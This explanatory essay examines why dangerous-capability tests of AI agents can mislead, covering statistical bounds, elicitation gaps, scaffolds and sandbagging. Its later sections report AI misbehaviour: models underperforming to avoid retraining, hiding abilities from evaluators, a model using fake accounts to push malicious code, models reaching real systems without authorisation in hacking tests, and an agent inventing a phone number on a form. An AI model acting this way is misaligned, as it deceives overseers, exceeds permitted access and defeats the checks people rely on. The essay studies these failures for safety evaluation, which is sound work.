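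Rewording a query can also change the result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite each harmful query 25 ways and compared the chance of a harmful answer across the versions. The probabilities were sensitive to small changes that kept the meaning the same, so an estimate from one query was a poor guide to the model's behaviour. However, estimates from many queries could accurately predict the risk on new ones.

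Independence matters even more when testers divide a long task into stages. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on tasks related to self-proliferation, an agent's ability to spread and sustain itself without human help. One task had four milestones. The researchers started each model at each milestone ten times, and every attempt failed. They reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. If they had instead watched ten complete attempts fail, the formula above would have given a bound of 26%.

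Most of that difference comes from assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that the researchers gave each milestone its own success rate, treated these rates as independent, and started by assuming that every value from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Multiplying four small rates then produces a tiny one. An agent that reaches the second milestone by itself may also be in a different position from one that the testers placed there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites later work which found that milestone methods can understate how often agents complete a whole task. The bound also covers only one attempt, so it guarantees nothing about an attacker who keeps trying.

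### Can a finite test cover every task?

A developer usually wants to make a claim about a large family of tasks, such as all attacks on company networks, after testing only a few of them. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, also presented at ICML, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove when this is possible. They define a capability as a summary of a model's results over a whole family, such as its average score in each environment or the number of inputs on which it fails. Their tester sees only the model's answers and can use earlier answers to choose each new query.

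Their positive result concerns average performance across several environments. If the environments have nothing in common, the tester has to sample each one separately, so going from ten environments to 1,000 takes 100 times as many tests. If they overlap enough, the tester can draw tasks from one common mixture and reweight the results to estimate the average in each environment. The number of tests needed is then of the order of

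(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where m is the number of environments, ε is the permitted error in each average, and δ is the permitted chance of missing that accuracy. V measures how badly the best single mixture covers the environments, and is small when they overlap heavily. If V stays the same and δ is 5%, going from ten environments to 1,000 less than doubles the tests needed.

The negative result concerns rules that must hold for every input. Wu and colleagues imagine one model that never fails and another that fails only on a hidden block of consecutive inputs. A tester who never queries that block gets identical answers from both. With 40-bit inputs, of which there are about a trillion, even 100 million queries cannot reliably distinguish a perfect model from one with 2,001 failures. The theorem covers simple logic circuits. Wu and colleagues expect a similar result for neural networks but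 have not proved it.

The same reasoning applies if the hidden block contains dangerous successes instead of errors. Random testing could show that such successes are rare but could not rule them out, and a single success would be enough for an attacker who knew the right input.

This worst-case theorem does not show that real models hide their abilities in this way. Some families of tasks have enough structure to rule it out. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which check whether the number of ones in a chosen set of bits is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs, so ten random queries would miss an error only about once in 1,000 times. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone who certifies a capability state their assumptions about the family of tasks. For hacking, a developer would have to explain why failure on the tested networks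 makes success on untested ones unlikely.

### The doubt that more trials do not remove

Running more trials reduces sampling error, the chance that a limited number of trials gives an unrepresentative result, but the tasks themselves may still misrepresent the danger. If an agent fails a puzzle 10,000 times, its developer can be confident that the agent is bad at that puzzle, but the agent could still be capable of the harm the puzzle was meant to test for.

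The same doubt applies to the proxy tasks in the safety case template. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, gives a biology example in which a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen stands in for an amateur's attempt to build a weapon with AI. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from it. A narrow test may also exclude the method the model would have used to succeed.

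Kaur measured one such mismatch. Prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to other prompts in the same benchmark as they were to about 9,000 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, however, whereas the benchmarks imitate deliberate attacks. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, and Kaur considers building such a collection more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

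The mismatch can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The network that Kimi K3 attacked has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers deliberately left open. On a separate test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of such flaws, the upper bound on its success rate would be 7%. But they all concern one piece of software, so the bound does not apply to attacks on anything else.

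Gaps in a set of tests matter most just above the danger threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by placing dangers on a single scale. At each level u, the tests have a sensitivity r(u), which describes how readily they detect an ability of that severity. Evaluators take the highest level they detect as their estimate of the system's danger. The model assumes no false alarms, so the estimate can never be too high and will usually be too low. If the system's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

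P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from y* to y

Only tests for levels between the threshold and the system's true ability affect this probability. Suppose the threshold is 5, the system is at 10, and the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level. The integral is 2.5, and the chance of a miss is about 8%. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, the chance rises to about 41%. In another of the paper's illustrations, the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, and the chance of a miss exceeds 80%.

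These numbers are invented, and Bova and colleagues say the sensitivity of real tests is hard to infer. Real dangers also may not fit on a single scale. But the model shows why a developer cannot make up for missing hard tests by running more easy ones.

### When an agent passes an easy test

Passing a test can also be misleading. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, argues that for most dangerous-capability tests, a pass does not show that the model is dangerous. AISI had found that leading models answered difficult biology questions as well as PhD students who had an hour per question and could look things up. But making a weapon takes more than knowledge, because laboratory procedures often fail at first and somebody has to work out why.

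A developer could next test whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. If it passes, a sceptic can reply that a novice would not know what to ask or how to handle the equipment. If it then helps novices in a real laboratory, the sceptic can say that the exercises were too simple. Righetti says that failing these tests suggests a model is probably safe, but passing them does not settle whether it is.

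This seems to contradict Barnett and Thiergart, who trust successes more than failures. The difference is mostly in how hard the test is. As with the template's easiest-first rule, a model that reliably fails an easy test is unlikely to manage a dangerous task that builds on it, but passing shows only that the model can do the easy part. If the test is almost as hard as the dangerous task, passing is alarming, and failing may mean only that the model fell slightly short. Barnett and Thiergart's warning applies to both kinds of test, since a failure is informative only if the testers tried hard enough to get the model to pass.

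Righetti worried that models would pass every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive safeguards. Models soon did well on some of those tests. When a benchmark for correcting laboratory instructions came out in July 2024, models were well below PhD level. By September, Transformer reports, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75%, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. In hacking, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of short, self-contained tasks. AISI is now building harder simulated networks and adding active defenders.

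Righetti proposes starting with a test that would settle the argument and working backwards. In his example, non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each gets $50,000, a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab, and perhaps three months. Half have an AI mentor and half have only the internet. They must find the method, buy the equipment and learn the practical skills themselves, and they are paid a large sum if they succeed. The internet-only group is essential because, if both groups usually succeeded, the danger would be real but restricting the AI would do little to reduce it.

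Such a trial would cost far more than the tests companies had announced by 2024, and parts of it might be too dangerous to run. Righetti suggests using a deliberately defective virus and leaving the riskiest steps to a trusted team working with law enforcement. People could still dispute who counts as a non-expert, which virus to use, and whether a 5% success rate is enough to justify drastic action. He wants developers and governments to agree, before a model passes, on tests hard and realistic enough that passing them would justify action.

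## How much ability do evaluators fail to bring out?

A developer can learn little from a failed test if the agent lacked the tools or time it needed. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Under-elicitation occurs when evaluators fail to do this, so the model scores below its ability. A model's score depends on the wording of its instructions, the tools it can use, the number of attempts it gets and the computing time allowed for each. It also depends on the scaffold, the software around the model that carries out its commands, feeds back the results and determines when to stop. Evaluators can also train the model on similar tasks before testing it.

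### Project Naptime

In 2024, Meta tested language models on CyberSecEval 2, its new set of hacking problems, and concluded that in their present state they were unlikely to disrupt how computers are attacked or defended. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on the problems involving buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory a program has set aside for it.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the format made the problems unrealistically hard. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single input that would break it, without reasoning in writing, running the program or learning from a near miss. They built a scaffold called Naptime, modelled on how human researchers work. It let the model browse the code, run scripts to calculate exact inputs and watch the program in a debugger, and it automatically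 checked whether each attack had worked. With Naptime, the same GPT-4 Turbo model scored 71% with one attempt at each problem and 100% with ten.

Extra attempts explain little of that gain. With Meta's original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo reached only 20% after 20 attempts, all of it from partial solutions. Wording mattered more for a weaker model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's mentioned that the solver had to exploit a flaw, and adding one sentence to say so raised Flash's score from 26% to 72% over 20 attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21% with the new tools and 19% without them, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability before a better scaffold helps.

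### Computing time

Naptime corrected an unusually restrictive test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined how much ability better-designed tests still miss, by varying the computing time that models could use. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can use per task. The researchers, most of them at AISI, ran six models on five benchmarks with unusually high caps. They also added data from two of AISI's hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models. Each model could submit up to 999 answers to a task. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the software showed the model whether each answer was right.

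| Benchmark | Usual cap, in tokens | New cap | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
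| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little partly because some evaluators already use large caps for them. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that success on those two rose by about 25% when the cap went from one million to ten million tokens. An evaluator who chose a cap at the low end of normal practice would miss much more ability than the table shows.

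Hacking tests are especially sensitive to the cap. On 71 short hacking puzzles, all ten models UK AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget did not reveal their limits. According to UK AISI, no model it tested could finish the 32-step network attack that Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts with a budget below 30 million tokens. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those most resemble a real attack. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on this network and on a simulated industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in computing time added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

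Newer models also make better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early as the budget grew, while later models' scores generally kept rising. A cap that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's, and the evaluator would then underestimate how fast models are improving.

No single way of using the budget works best on every test. When McFadyen and colleagues split it across ten shorter runs instead of one long one, the average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. They used simple, general methods, so a determined team could probably get higher scores. But their scoring was generous in counting a task as solved if any of the model's answers was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. That scoring suits hacking, where an attacker can run an exploit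 to see if it works, better than laboratory advice, where checking each answer is slow and expensive.

### Scaffolds and broken tools

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five recent models, each with three scaffolds, on a benchmark of everyday research tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, another wrote a complete plan first, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap was six points.

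The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder tasks. However, the simplest scaffold used a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the gap.

Many failures have more mundane causes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that in many agent evaluations, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks. It also describes a case in which researchers raised scores on a hacking test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. In another of its examples, AISI found that it had underestimated models on a different hacking test because some of them refused to continue, either ending the test abruptly or staying in it but no longer working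 on the task. An evaluator who reads the full record of a run can spot these problems, but in a table of scores they look like ordinary failures.

A test can also hide ability by being too easy. If two models score close to 100%, the scores don't show which is stronger or by how much. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used an AI judge to compare how models solved easy tasks, then used its verdicts to predict their results on harder ones. The error was about a fifth of that from assuming each new model matched the previous generation's average. But when ability jumped with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated them.

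### Several models at once, and models out of date

Developers usually test one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models, mostly from 2025, ten times each on 16 benchmarks. They estimated that a user who always knew which model was best for each question would make 54% fewer errors, on average, than the best single model. If the user could also run every model ten times and have a free and perfect judge pick the right answer, the reduction would be 82%.

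The claim in the paper's subtitle that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance" is misleading. The average score rises from 82% to 95%, and some of that rise would happen by luck. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, the combined score is 100%, but 210 random guesses at each question would almost certainly include the right option too. The rise on TerminalBench, from 41% to 74% at 47 times the cost, is more worrying because an agent is unlikely to finish a long command-line task by guessing. The assumption of a perfect judge is also more realistic for hacking than for most other harms, since an attacker can often check an exploit by running it.

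Policymakers who rely on academic research face a different gap, because many papers test outdated models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. They ranked the models using an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

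Most papers do not give test dates, so the auditors often had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a ranked model, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Either the estimated dates inflate the main figure, or researchers who report dates also tend to choose newer models. The audit does not show that any particular finding is wrong, since a newer model might have failed the same test. But about half of the abstracts contain conclusions about "AI" in general, and only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models report whether reasoning was switched on.

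Small shortfalls in a test can combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a test in which nine aspects, such as the choice of model, tools and scaffold, each retain 90% of what the best choice would achieve. If the effects were independent, the test would show only 0.9^9, or 39%, of the full ability. In practice the effects interact. For example, extra computing time can partly make up for a poor scaffold.

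### Trials in the real world

Benchmarks can also make agents look better than they are. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that a task precise enough for a computer to grade is also precise enough for a developer to train on. Test questions leak into training data, and benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work. In the Naptime results, GPT-4 Turbo reached 76% with 20 attempts on a second group of problems, partly because many of the programs had an unintended flaw that was easy to trigger. With the flaw removed, it scored 55%. Glazunov and Brand also warned that a puzzle always contains a flaw, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look.

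Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations instead, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human. Researchers then study the record of the attempt in detail. In the group's first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. This required signing the software, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review.

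The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A conventional coding benchmark would not have shown that an agent could handle the whole process.

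One success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it will succeed. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent did by itself, and two groups that run similar trials may get results they cannot compare.

### Gains that arrive after the test

People can make a model more capable after its release without retraining it from scratch. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these improvements "non-model gains" and describes three main kinds.

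- Inference gain comes from more computing time. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- Systems gain comes from better scaffolds and tools, or from extra training for a narrow purpose. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.
- Asset gain comes from restricted data or equipment, such as a government's private list of software flaws or unpublished data on a pathogen.

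A test result describes a model with a particular scaffold and budget, at a particular time. If a developer had judged GPT-4 Turbo safe because it scored 5% on buffer overflows, Naptime would have overturned that judgement within months, without a new model. Once somebody publishes a good scaffold, others can copy it with very little effort. Evaluators find asset gains harder to anticipate because they rarely have access to the restricted material, but few attackers can use these gains, for the same reason.

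One objection is that the underlying model limits what anyone can achieve. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results with Naptime support this, and many of the most impressive scaffolds ran on models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that cheaper routes to a dangerous ability put it within reach of more people, even if the most capable system gets no better. Like Redwood Research, they suggest judging a model by what a particular attacker could get out of it, and retesting it as techniques improve. Evaluators could also try to forecast the gains. This looks most promising for computing time, because performance tends to follow regular curves, and least promising for restricted assets, because nobody has a good estimate of even their present effect.

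### Do companies' reports support their claims?

Outsiders mostly learn about a developer's tests from the report it publishes with a model. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticised the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, mainly because the companies did not explain why their results showed that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3, for example, had matched or beaten human experts on three biology tests. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, but did not explain why it thought they could not do so yet. Google DeepMind gave results for six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human scores.

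Stein-Perlman's second complaint was poor elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one of its models, while the outside evaluator METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman says he picked these examples because they were bad, and that the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison.

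Some reports from 2026 partly answer the first complaint. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, explains what its hacking tests can and cannot show. Because OpenAI treated the agent as High for hacking anyway, under-elicitation could not have weakened its safeguards against hacking. It could still have led OpenAI to the wrong conclusion about AI self-improvement, which it based on test results.

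The second complaint is harder to settle, because readers need to know the token budget, the tools, the number of attempts and whether the testers used a version that refuses requests. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out important context, including the level and type of access the testers had to the model. There is some evidence that openness has since got worse. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an index of how much AI developers disclose, whose average score fell from 58 to 40 between its last two editions. The index covers far more than safety tests, so it is only indirect evidence about elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the score changes with computing time. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test did not find the model's limit.

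### The advantage that evaluators have

Redwood Research's upper bound holds only if evaluators get at least as much out of a model as attackers will. For misuse, evaluators start with large advantages. A developer can test a version of the model without safety training, so refusals do not lower the score. It can also train that version on the dangerous task, give it a large budget, study every failure, fix the scaffold and try again. Most attackers have to use the public product, with its refusals, filters and monitoring, and may lose their accounts before they finish.

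The same advantages help with many of the gains that come after release. A developer that controls the weights can test a new scaffold when it appears and tighten access if the scaffold makes the model dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart note that capable attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend months on a model that is no better than they are. They also think elicitation may become easier as developers train models to work as agents. However, Starace found that the strongest Anthropic model depended heavily on its scaffold, which is evidence against that.

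Developers still have to make full use of their advantages. The Naptime researchers worked for one of OpenAI's rivals and did not modify GPT-4 Turbo itself, but with better tools they far outperformed Meta's testers.

The advantage largely disappears once attackers have the weights. They can then remove the refusals, train the model on whatever they like and keep trying for years. Experts believe a determined state could steal the weights of leading models, and attackers don't need to steal weights that have been published. UK AISI put the gap between the best models with published weights and the best proprietary models at four to eight months, so an ability that is behind a company's filters today may soon be available without them.

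State attackers are a problem even if the weights are secure, since they may have secret data and more specialists than the evaluators. Their true skill is classified, so a developer cannot easily tell how good its own testers need to be. Barnett and Thiergart expect such attackers to invest heavily in a model that offers them something new or lets them automate attacks on a large scale, even if it is less skilled than a human expert.

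Evaluators need to do more than outperform human attackers when the danger comes from the agent itself. Extra training helps only where people can supply examples or recognise success. People can train a model to exploit known kinds of software flaw, but they have no examples of kinds nobody has discovered. An agent might also deliberately underperform. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that established methods cannot give high confidence about the worst harm a model could do.

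## Can a low score be trusted if the agent may be holding back?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines sandbagging as a model concealing its true capabilities, which may mislead developers about the harm it could do. An agent with hostile goals has a reason to fail a hacking test, because a low score brings weaker safeguards. Poor tools and small computing budgets can lower any model's score, but sandbagging lowers the scores of models that have something to hide, so the test is then most likely to be wrong about the most dangerous agents.

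Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 models have a dangerous ability and 20 of them are also misaligned. If poor elicitation makes the tests miss one capable model in ten at random, 20 capable models pass, of which two are misaligned. If all 20 misaligned models also sandbag successfully, 38 capable models pass, of which 20 are misaligned. Sandbagging nearly doubles the number of capable models that the tests miss, but increases the number of misaligned ones tenfold.

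Repeating the test does not help, since a model that is holding back can fail 299 trials as easily as ten. A developer also cannot correct the score by adding a typical shortfall, because the model may control how far below its ability it performs.

To hold back only during tests, a model must recognise that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and Google DeepMind has reported it in Gemini 3.7 Flash. It also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. In a UK AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was due to better training or evaluation awareness. Barnett and Thiergart see the same difficulty with "honeypots",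 which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Misbehaving in a honeypot shows that a model is misaligned, but behaving well doesn't show that it is aligned, because it may have recognised the test.

### Would a model do it?

Taylor and colleagues say frontier models already have many of the abilities that sandbagging requires. Some can tell that they are being tested, and some can adjust their answers to match the performance of a weaker system. There is less evidence about whether they would choose to sandbag.

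*Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and gave it data-analysis questions that supposedly measured its ability to falsify research. They told the model that it had answered ten questions correctly, that models with more than ten correct answers would be retrained to remove their capacity for sabotage, and that it needed a low score to stay in use. They conclude that a model might sandbag if it believes oversight is effective. But their prompt stated both the threat and the way to avoid it, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a model would do unprompted.

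A model can also score below its ability without planning to. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge may only suppress it. Training a model not to refuse requests may teach it to do badly without saying so. And a dishonest developer could train a model to fail an auditor's tests, much as Volkswagen built cars to cheat on emissions tests.

### Models with a password

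The main remedy is to train the model on the task before testing it. If the model has the skill, a few correct examples may be enough to make it use it fully, whatever caused it to hold back. To measure how well this works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password. They trained each model on good answers to prompts with the password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password, and compared the results with the model's score when it had the password.

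They did this for programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice questions. How much they recovered depended on what the evaluators had available.

| What the evaluators had | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| One good example of a task with long answers | Often most of the hidden ability |
| A few hundred good multiple-choice answers | Most of the hidden ability |
| Good examples from only one subject | Usually as much as with examples from every subject |
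| Good examples from a subject where the model was not holding back | Little |
| Examples from a weaker model | Only part, however many examples they used |
| No examples, but a way to mark answers | Most of it in programming and code criticism, if the model's visible answers were good enough to start with |

Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for hacking and weapons-related abilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result for weaker examples weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test.

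When evaluators have no examples, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever it did when it succeeded. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. The locked mathematics model imitated a model that was very bad at mathematics, so it rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce, and training recovered much less of its ability. A model that produced random text instead of attempting the task had no successes to reinforce.

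Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a naturally hidden ability might be harder to unlock than a password-locked one, because the lock is a simple rule added to a model that has already practised the skill. In a small experiment with models that had the lock from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, though the total was still small. They did not study models that developers had deliberately made resistant to retraining.

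### A game between two teams

Unlike the 2024 researchers, a real evaluator would not know which models were locked. Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, therefore set up a blind test. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they were given a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. A "blue team" had to work out which models were underperforming.

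In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct examples. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly. Guessing would have got two or three right on average.

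Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a rise in score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

This distinction matters less for an inability argument, because to estimate what a model can do, a developer can train it, test it again and use the higher score, without deciding why the first score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for the short term. Retraining and retesting do not show whether the model is hostile.

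However, the training has to use examples of the same task. When the blue team used examples from tasks on which the models were not holding back, the training did not reveal the hidden ability, which agrees with the 2024 result. Training the models not to refuse requests also failed. So an evaluator who has not thought of a particular danger is unlikely to uncover it by accident.

The game involved few models, its sandbaggers were all built from Llama 3.3 70B, and its tests had clear right answers. The researchers also trained these sandbaggers directly to underperform. A model that decides to sandbag through its own reasoning might be easier to catch, because evaluators could read that reasoning, or harder to unlock, because it might resist the training. Taylor and colleagues say password-locked models may be the easier kind to unlock.

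Later work has not produced a dependable detector. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews the research and describes substantial progress, but reports that probes work differently on different models and generalise poorly from one type of deception to another. Training on the task therefore remains better supported than detection.

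### Abilities that nobody can demonstrate

Training on the task needs examples, and Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can supply them for abilities humans lack, such as spotting a new class of software flaw.

In the password experiments, examples from a weaker performer recovered part of the ability, so human examples might show that a superhuman agent is better than it appears, but not how much better. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem in hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack worked even if nobody could have written it. But there is nothing to reinforce if the agent never succeeds during training.

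The objection is therefore strongest for thresholds above human ability. Apprentices can write the examples needed to test whether an agent can match a cybersecurity apprentice, but nobody can write them for an agent that might outwit every human who oversees it.

### Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument that depends on whether a low score can be trusted when the agent may be holding back. One part considers whether a misaligned model could use its access inside an organisation to cause a catastrophe, for instance by altering the results of safety research. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic uses internally.

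Anthropic's argument has eight claims. The first is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on to evaluate and restrain them. The third is that models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment of a kind Anthropic does not know about that would appear across a broad range of inputs. Anthropic bases this partly on not having observed any. Part of the fifth claim is that a model trying to cause harm would have to make many attempts, and Anthropic would probably notice at least one.

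Both claims treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence, which is reasonable only if misbehaviour would probably have been visible. Let p be the chance, before looking, that a model is misaligned, and d the chance that oversight would have revealed it. If well-behaved models never raise a false alarm, then

P(misaligned | nothing seen) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10%. If oversight would catch a misaligned model 95% of the time, a clean record reduces the chance of misalignment to about 0.6%. If oversight would catch one only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. The case for a high d depends on Anthropic's first claim, and the company acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too.

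### Is the argument circular?

Anthropic's evidence for the first claim includes tests of its models' ability to hide things. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at acting selectively. These results do not depend on assuming that the models are well behaved. The argument would be circular if Anthropic's only evidence were that it had never caught its models hiding anything.

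This evidence comes from evaluations, and thezvi objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might know it was being evaluated. Low scores are strong evidence against the possibility that a model has these abilities and uses them when asked, but weak evidence against the possibility that it is hiding them, because its scores would then look like those of a weak model. So the first claim assumes part of what it is meant to establish in the case of a hostile model that is already good at sandbagging, though the argument as a whole is not circular.

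Anthropic needs evidence that such a model could not easily control. The training described above could provide some, if evaluators applied it to tests of concealment. A model's internal activity could provide more, and thezvi finds some reassurance in what Anthropic presents. Past models also provide evidence, since a model that is slightly good at hiding should appear, and probably be caught, before one that is very good at it. But one limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

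Evidence also comes from behaviour outside planned tests of concealment. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by METR, says that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers. Recent incidents in which models broke into other companies' systems left a great deal of evidence in logs and written reasoning. This gives Anthropic's first claim some support from outside the company. However, people can only study the incidents they have found, and any that left little evidence would be missing from the sample.

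Some of the models involved also had little reason to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. If a model acts openly in what it takes to be a simulation, that is only weak evidence that it could not conceal a real attack.

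These cases also show that an agent can leave evidence without anybody noticing it. Anthropic found three of the incidents when it searched about 141,000 transcripts in July. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further cases of similar or worse severity, though the scan was not designed to find misbehaviour without internet access.

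In the formula above, d is therefore the chance that misbehaviour leaves visible evidence multiplied by the chance that somebody finds it. Anthropic's first claim concerns only the chance that misbehaviour leaves evidence. If the two chances were 95% and 50%, d would be 47.5%, and a clean record would lower the chance of misalignment only from 10% to about 5.5%. Better searches can raise the chance of finding the evidence without any change in the models.

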